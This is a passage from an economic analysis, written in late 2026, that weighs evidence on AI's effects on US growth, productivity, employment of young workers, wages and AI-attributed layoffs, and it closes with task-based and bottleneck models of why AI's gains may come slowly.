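Neither calculation shows how the economy would have looked without the boom. To estimate that, the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending goes to imports. In the model, the extra spending makes GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend, raises the effect to 0.6 percent.

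These effects are on the level of GDP and built up over a little more than two years, so together they come to roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, about half of it from share prices. Furman notes that this is the result of just one model and thinks the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller. The simulation excludes any productivity gains from the new equipment or the use of AI.

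The effect is small partly because the economy was already close to full employment, so data centres compete with other projects for workers and money. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers. Furman calculates that, after adjusting for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13 percent in a year. Some of the money also goes to higher prices instead of extra equipment. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter. Anyone who subtracts AI investment from GDP growth to estimate growth without AI therefore wrongly counts foreign production as American and wrongly assumes that the builders and money would otherwise have stayed idle.

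### A hundred billion dollars in a $34 trillion economy

The $100 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July gives another sense of scale. Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about $33,600 billion. The two companies' sales are then:

$100 billion ÷ $33,600 billion ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP

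This shows that the leading AI companies are still small compared with the economy and with the construction boom they are part of. It doesn't measure how much they add to GDP, which counts only the value each firm adds. If a company sells $100 of AI and pays $60 of that to a cloud provider, it has added $40. When a law firm buys AI, the price of its legal services already includes that cost, so adding AI sales to legal sales would count the AI twice. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI developers now make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, but gross output also includes what firms pay their suppliers.

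Revenue is an even worse measure of what customers gain. Two firms may each pay an AI company $1 million, adding equally to its sales, even if one saves $5 million by using AI and the other gets nothing. If AI made the American economy 1 percent more productive, the gain would be $336 billion a year, more than three times the two companies' revenue. The ratio of 0.3 percent therefore doesn't rule out a large economic effect.

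Growth depends on how much sales rise, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales rose by at least $70 billion in the first seven months of 2026. That increase is only about 0.2 percent of GDP, which would be easy to miss in quarterly growth figures that the BEA revises by 0.7 or 0.9 percentage points.

### Signs that AI users are producing more

The case that AI has already made work more productive starts with timing. The Kansas City Fed finds that output per hour has moved further above its 2010–2019 trend since late 2022, when people began using ChatGPT and its rivals. *Q1 2026*, a bulletin on American productivity, put trend productivity growth at 2.5 percent in early 2026 and called it the strongest since the 1997–2005 revival.

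The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector rose by 13.7 percent between mid-2025 and mid-2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy. The averages since 2010 were 7.68 percent for the sector and 1.22 percent for the economy. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing.

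The information sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. It grew about six percentage points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy. The whole economy grew about 0.95 points faster than usual on this measure, so by this rough calculation the sector could explain over 40 percent of the improvement.

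Evidence from professional services, another industry that uses AI heavily, also supports the optimists. Li finds that the industry's contribution to national productivity growth has risen more than any other's since before the pandemic. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues find that executives surveyed by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds also reported gains, mostly through innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs.

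The computer boom of the 1990s offers some reason to take early signs seriously. The San Francisco Fed used a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and calculated the probability that it is in a high one. At the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. When the bank gave the model only data up to 1997, the results were similarly uncertain, though the boom was already under way. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because the boom became clearer after statisticians revised the data.

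### Reasons to credit something else

AI also spread too late to have started the recent pickup in productivity, though it may have helped sustain it. Output per hour began growing faster at the start of 2023, but fewer than 4 percent of firms were using AI in production that September. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly predates today's AI. They think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

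Li's breakdown suggests that the extra point of growth in output per hour came mostly from giving workers more equipment and using existing people and machines more intensively. Since early 2023, these two sources have contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double what they did between 2005 and 2022, which accounts for roughly 0.6 of the extra point. The other possible sources are more skilled and experienced workers and better methods (total factor productivity), and total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2. More intensive use usually fades with the business cycle, since there is a limit to how hard a firm can run its machines and staff.

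The small rise in total factor productivity is good evidence against a revolution in how people work, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. Soto and colleagues warn that productivity statistics may confuse gains from extra equipment with gains from better methods. If a firm buys AI software and its staff produce more, growth accounting can attribute the increase to additional capital. Some of the 1.3 points could therefore come from AI.

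The comparison between industries is harder for optimists to explain. According to Li, professional services is the only one of the industries that use AI most to have increased its contribution to productivity growth. Information, finance and education have not. Soto and colleagues compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the highly exposed industries, but it did before too, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady.

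Li's finding on the information sector seems to contradict the St. Louis Fed's, but the two cover different periods. Li compares 2024 and 2025 with 2006 to 2019, while the St. Louis Fed's jump of 13.7 percent runs to the middle of 2026, so it may be too recent to appear in Li's comparison. New data centres could also explain the jump. They are part of the sector and hold a lot of expensive equipment but few workers, so opening more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody outside it becomes more productive.

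Executives' reports need similar caution, since Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains lag those executives perceive. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes a different weakness in some estimates based on the time workers save, which assume that workers put all of that time to productive use. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may not spend that hour working.

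The Canadian bank BMO reports that most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. The extra 0.2 points of total factor productivity growth fall in the middle of that range, though AI may not be responsible for them. Anthropic's estimate, which it lowered in early 2026, is 1.0 to 1.2 points. That is about the size of the whole speed-up since 2023, so AI could be adding that much today only if it caused almost all of the speed-up. Furman's judgement that the signs are visible "if you squint" seems about right. AI has probably added something to productivity, but most of the improvement since 2023 has other causes.

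### What GDP leaves out

GDP could be missing part of AI's benefit, because it counts what people pay for a service but not any value they get beyond that price. If someone stops paying a translator $50 and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $50 at first, although the customer is better off. GDP also mostly misses improvements in service that don't change the price, such as better care from doctors who consult chatbots.

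Price changes can distort measured productivity even when customers do pay. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, halves the price, and prepares as many as before. Revenue falls by half, but output per hour doubles. Statisticians will record that gain only if they account for the lower price. Otherwise, they will treat the fall in revenue as a fall in output and record no change in productivity. Soto and colleagues point to this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

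Statistics also miss much of the value of what firms build for themselves. A company that spends a year training staff and redesigning its work around AI is investing, but the accounts record much of the effort as an ordinary cost. Productivity looks worse than it is while firms are reorganising. When AI improves a service that one business sells to another, the gain may appear in the customer's industry, which makes it hard to trace.

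If GDP really grew by 10 percent, rather than the measured 2.2 percent or so, statisticians must have missed about $2.6 trillion of new value in one year because of these gaps. That is about $7,700 for every American, and 26 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. For growth to stay at 10 percent, statisticians would have to miss a similar additional amount the next year. It is hard to believe that AI created so much unrecorded value when executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

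Statisticians were already undercounting the value of free search engines and online maps in the 2010s, so undercounting alone doesn't show that true growth is faster than the official rate. The amount of missing value would have to increase, because an unchanged amount would leave growth about the same.

The official figures could omit a smaller boom, though. An extra percentage point of growth would be about $336 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. Omitting that much seems possible if many people are getting free tutoring, legal explanations and medical advice that they would otherwise have paid for or gone without. True growth would then be a little over 3 percent, close to the American average since 1947.

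## Jobs and wages so far

GDP can miss the value of free tutoring, but statisticians would soon notice if millions of people lost their jobs, because they ask households every month who is working. Amodei made the best-known prediction of such losses. In May 2025, he predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen recount in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). He also told the news site Axios that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years. Both periods run until May 2030, so he could still be right.

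Others expected AI to hurt employment sooner. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) contrasts such remarks with one by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

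In November 2026, 4.0 percent of the American workforce was unemployed, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). At the lower end of Amodei's range, about 17 million people would be looking for work instead of 6.9 million.

The unemployment rate makes the job market look healthier than it is, though. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when economists had expected them to grow by 86,000. It also reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months. By most estimates that is enough to hold unemployment steady, because with net immigration close to zero, few extra workers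 need jobs.

Recent graduates have a harder time, and their unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. Fairlie and Wu checked whether it jumped when the class of 2026 started looking for work. Using the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer, but it was not unusually high in summer 2026 and did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. So Fink's fear did not come true, although the survey covers too few recent graduates to rule out a modest rise.

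### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records cover far more young workers than the household survey, and they give the best evidence that AI may be hurting some of them. Economists call an occupation "exposed" when current AI could do or speed up a large share of its tasks. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow full-time workers in each group. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

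Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 percent of its November 2022 level instead of 110 percent). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025.

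Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Among the young, the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, with no such pattern where people mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, than knowledge picked up on the job.

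Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks have found similar results. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed find in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that employment declines are associated with AI exposure only among younger workers. Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed finds in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag reported in 2025 that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, according to a review by the think tank Brookings. Kaymak's more recent data may explain the difference.

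### How the total can hold steady

The losses among young workers hardly affect total employment, because the group is so small. People aged 22 to 25 make up just under a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. For every 1,000 workers at the start, the changes come to roughly this:

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
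| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 962 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,060 |

Total employment grew by 6 percent while the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent. If those jobs had grown as fast as young people's other jobs, there would be 63 of them instead of 51. The difference of 12 is about 1 percent of the final employment total and could easily go unnoticed in a national statistic.

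This can happen without anyone losing a job. Suppose a firm has 20 junior analysts, and five of them leave or are promoted each year. If it hires only four replacements a year, it will have 17 junior analysts after three years, or 15 percent fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that roughly this happened in exposed occupations. Young people left or lost their jobs no more often than before, but firms hired fewer of them.

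The people whom firms didn't hire still need work, and longer searches raise unemployment. Suppose 1 percent of workers become unemployed each month, and 24 percent of the unemployed find a job. Unemployment settles at the rate where the two flows are equal:

1 ÷ (1 + 24) = 4 percent

If only 19 percent of unemployed people find a job each month, the unemployment rate rises to 5 percent even with no increase in layoffs. Kaymak finds that unemployment rose in occupations exposed to AI because people took longer to find new jobs, not because more of them were laid off.

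However, AI exposure explains only part of the decline in job-finding. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed measured how much each group of workers contributed to that decline between July 2023 and March 2026. The chances of leaving unemployment fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But they are a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most about a third of the total decline. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. Most of the difficulty of finding a job would probably remain without AI.

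The whole job market has also become what economists call "low-hire, low-fire", meaning companies keep their staff but hire few new people. This is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. According to CIO Dive, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with jobs fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among people aged 25 to 64. They think AI has had an effect, but only a narrow one so far.

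### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. They then adjusted for other differences between those occupations to test other explanations for the gap, and they don't claim that AI caused all of it.

| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
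| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How common remote work is | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. But adjusting for rates changes almost nothing, because the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity to rates is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that rates affect overall employment but don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

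Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, and later cut back. Young people's employment in exposed occupations surged by about 13 points relative to other occupations in 2020. That lead had disappeared by late 2022, and the exposed occupations then fell roughly 17 points behind. But the gap looks much the same when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. This also counts against a tax explanation. From 2022, American companies could not immediately deduct research costs, including software development, which might have discouraged them from hiring programmers but would not explain why fewer young people worked in other exposed jobs.

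Timing is a better argument against AI as the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet find that job postings in occupations exposed to AI also began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, according to Brookings. Employ America, a research group, shows that recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers peaked in summer 2021 and began to shrink before ChatGPT appeared. AI can't have started declines that began before firms had these tools, but it could have prolonged them.

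Deming suspects that remote work is a cause, perhaps because beginners are harder to train when they aren't in the office. OPB reports that the New York Fed found companies less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and found that AI did not explain graduates' higher unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also see some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026. In the ADP data, though, the gap persists in occupations that people can't do from home. Remote work probably explains some of the weak hiring, but not most of this gap.

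Adjusting for education has a larger effect, halving the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt educated workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge taught at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap of eight points is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

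The most serious doubt is whether the ADP figures represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but about two points in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample has few very small firms and a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country does. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that revisions to the Census survey explain part of it.

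AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, since the gap kept widening as AI improved and is largest where people hand tasks to it. But the true national effect could be much smaller than 19 percent.

### Denmark, Yale and the missing office jobs

Denmark's official records allow a more direct test, because researchers can link them to surveys of who uses AI. For the first version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes for those that did not.

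Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some way and that workers reported being more productive. Yet it found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, even in early-career jobs, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. According to a summary of the paper by the University of Chicago's business school, employers mostly reorganised tasks and gave people new ones, such as overseeing AI.

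The Danish result is hard to reconcile with a large effect on young workers. It is weaker evidence about the newest AI, because it covers two years of chatbot use before today's more capable agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss effects on the whole market. For example, if every accounting firm hires fewer trainees because it expects AI to do their work, firms that already use AI will look no different from the rest.

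Yale's Budget Lab tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. The lab's researchers wrote for Brookings that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, but they found a broadly stable labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

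This is good evidence against mass automation but poor evidence about how beginners are faring. Twelve missing jobs per 1,000 would shift the mix of occupations by about one percentage point at most. If a firm replaced a 23-year-old programmer with a 40-year-old one, the mix wouldn't change.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate of lost work from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the job market. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued on its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may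 explain part of the shortfall.

Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and all 1.5 million people were unemployed, they would account for less than one percentage point of the unemployment rate. That would be a serious loss, but far smaller than what Amodei described.

### Little change in pay

If AI made workers less valuable, employers could cut their pay instead of hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of this. Base pay has changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young people shows no obvious link with exposure. Among workers who stayed at the same firm, those in exposed jobs got somewhat smaller rises, at all ages. The figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter a lot in well-paid office jobs, and employers may be slow to adjust salaries.

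New graduates seem to have done worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially five percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 percent less. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

This doesn't contradict the steady salaries in the ADP records. Suppose every graduate in a subject used to become an analyst on $60,000, and now a quarter of them take jobs that pay $40,000. The graduates' average pay falls to $55,000, even though neither job pays less than before. But such moves don't seem to have become common among graduates as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and remains below its level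 after the Great Recession.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies are citing AI as a reason for layoffs much more often. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 160 percent more than a year earlier and 21 percent of all cuts, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They attributed 20,992 to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October.

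The total number of cuts fell, which makes AI's share look larger. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 692,510 cuts through November, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. Much of that drop came from government, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts by the same point in 2025, but cuts elsewhere also fell by roughly a quarter. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI equal only about 2 percent of the number of people unemployed in November.

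An employer's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of their real cause. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or who is losing customers, may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Fairlie and Wu report that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. He may well be right about many of those cuts, though his investments in technology companies give him reason to play down job losses.

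Announcements also describe planned job reductions rather than completed ones. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. CFi.CN says the company will do so through automation, which could mean AI or ordinary factory machinery. Some of those workers may retire rather than be laid off.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that a better test is whether a company's plan specifies the work AI will change. Some recent announcements may come closer to passing. Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, are now tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done.

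The Challenger figures may overstate AI's role in layoffs, but they could also miss much of its effect, because companies don't announce the people they decide not to hire. SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI shows up more in merging jobs and avoiding new hires than in layoffs.

### Ten years after Hinton's warning about radiologists

Hinton was wrong about jobs when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, even though AI did become good at reading scans. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

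Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's working time, and AI halves the time each scan takes. Each patient then needs three quarters as much time, so one radiologist can serve a third more patients. Hospitals need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients who need scans grows by less than a third. Doctors may also order more scans if they become faster and cheaper. Hinton based his jobs forecast on how well AI could read scans, without allowing for radiologists' other work or for growing demand. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would now have far too few radiologists.

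The radiology example is a good reason to doubt forecasts that a job will vanish because AI can perform its most visible skill. It is weaker evidence that office jobs in general are safe. The AI that Hinton had in mind did one narrow task, while today's systems can write, code and search. Hospitals also need a qualified doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, but no law requires a software company to hire junior programmers. In the ADP data, experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have done well, as radiologists have, but beginners have not.

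### How far "no job loss" holds

The evidence strongly supports Hanania's claim that mass job loss has not appeared. Unemployment is 4 percent and lower than a year ago, the Danish and Yale researchers find no broad decline, and even generous estimates of the missing office jobs are small relative to the whole workforce. The claim that nobody is out of work because of AI is much harder to defend. Firms are hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most, and other explanations don't fully account for this.

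The evidence supports a claim about the labor market as a whole better than one about individual workers. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer gains little from 40-year-old programmers still being employed. But even if AI caused the whole 11 percent fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, that is far less than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei warned about. Steady employment is weak evidence that AI can't replace people because, according to the threshold argument, jobs could look safe until AI can do all of the work.

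## Why capable AI may change the economy slowly

A job can look safe until AI does all of it, but output should start rising as soon as AI saves people time. Economists have several explanations for why output has risen so little. These can all be true at once, but they have different implications. If firms are still reorganising, the gains are delayed, but if most of what people pay for depends on work that AI can't improve, the gains will stay small until that changes.

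### From tasks to totals

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A saving on one kind of work helps the whole economy only in proportion to how much the economy spends on that work:

productivity gain ≈ share of all costs in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Under Hulten's theorem, if AI cuts costs by 30 percent on tasks that make up a tenth of the economy's costs, total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent, or 0.3 percentage points a year over ten years. *AI Economics* (2026) calculates the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by multiplying together the share of work tasks that AI can do, the share of those where using AI is worth the cost, and labour's share of all costs.

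The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to argue that AI will do little for growth in the next decade. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks, that firms would find it worth using on about 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it would cut the labour cost of each by about 27 percent. With labour at 57 percent of costs, the gain is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.007

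Acemoglu's estimate is 0.7 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. A gap that large doesn't require a tenfold disagreement about any single input, because doubling each of the three inputs that describe AI multiplies the result by eight.

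How much time AI saves per task is especially uncertain. TIME reports that Anthropic's researchers studied how people use Claude at work and estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if it spread fully within ten years. Anthropic later lowered this estimate. Conversations with Claude suggest that AI cuts the time a task takes by about 80 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead uses savings of 26 to 36 percent, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the conversations probably overstate the saving on an average task.

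Korinek and colleagues built the model behind Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. They measure the gain per task as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means the task's cost falls by 36 percent. Labour's share of costs is 60 percent throughout.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
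| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain each time (log) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total factor productivity gain, by the formula | 0.3–0.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP above its path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The paper compares its modest scenario with Acemoglu's estimate and its substantial one with Aghion and Bunel's. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also respond to AI by investing in more equipment.

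The 2026 column is the most useful for Hanania's argument. If AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of them, it has raised productivity by less than half a percent in total since 2024. The small size of that gain is enough to explain why it is hard to find in the national statistics. AI could also become far more capable without raising productivity much. If it reached the extreme scenario's level tomorrow, it would affect half of all tasks and cut their cost by more than half. But if people still used it for only a tenth of those tasks, productivity would rise by 2.4 percent, about as much as the American economy normally grows in a year.

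*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's method leaves out AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth if more fields came to rely on computing power. This is a serious omission for a forecast of several decades. But Korinek and colleagues include a research effect, and even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take a long time to accumulate. They call this a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, the kind of feedback that the self-improvement loop depends on.

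### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem works well for small savings but badly for very large ones. When a task becomes almost free, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements matter less and less. Other tasks, which economists call weak links, then limit output. In the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have prevented the explosion.

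Suppose a law firm spends half its costs on research and half on advising clients, and needs both to handle a case. One simple formula for its output is:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/R + 0.5/A)

R is the amount of research and A the amount of advice, each set to 1 at the start, so output is also 1. Now let AI make research a hundred times more productive while the same people go on giving the same amount of advice:

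1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.98

If a firm's work is half research and half advice, a hundredfold improvement in research less than doubles its output. If prices reflect what each task is worth to the firm, research then falls from half of its costs to about 1 percent. Another hundredfold improvement in research would raise output by only 1 percent, while doubling the amount of advice would almost double it.

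The same shift can happen across an economy. As manufactured goods and software get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as childcare and nursing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Overall growth then depends more and more on the sectors where productivity grows least.

The law firm example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps everyone in the same job. If the researchers could all become advisers as research got easier, the firm would move most of them and its output would rise about 3.3 times. So bottlenecks depend partly on how easily people can change jobs. Korinek and colleagues find that, of the unemployed management, professional, sales and office workers who found new jobs in the 2010s, only 19 percent found them outside those occupations.

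Jones and Tonetti give a more general formula. If a group of tasks with share *s* of all costs becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It was 0.5 in the law firm. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 percent richer at that value. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. The result depends heavily on σ:

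| σ | Effect on GDP of infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up by nearly a fifth |
| 0.5 | Up by half |
| 0.75 | More than triples |
| 1 | No limit |

They prefer 0.3, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. The bottleneck argument is therefore less secure than its examples suggest. At 0.5, though, it gives a reasonable sense of scale. A 50 percent gain spread over 15 years would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then be the strongest sustained in generations, but still far below 10 percent.

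History partly supports the argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an essay by Jones, notes that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet average American income has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change the trend either. But computers sped up calculation and left people to decide what to calculate. If AI starts making those decisions too, the record of earlier machines will be less useful for predicting its effects.

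Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures to see how fast the weak links might disappear. When machines improve at the pace they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. When machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real once incomes are infinite, but its results for the years before that are more informative. The faster simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early.

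Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make some of its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system needs to damage only one link.

### Gains that arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the Solow paradox. The statistics improved in the boom that began in 1996, but by then firms had been buying computers for decades.

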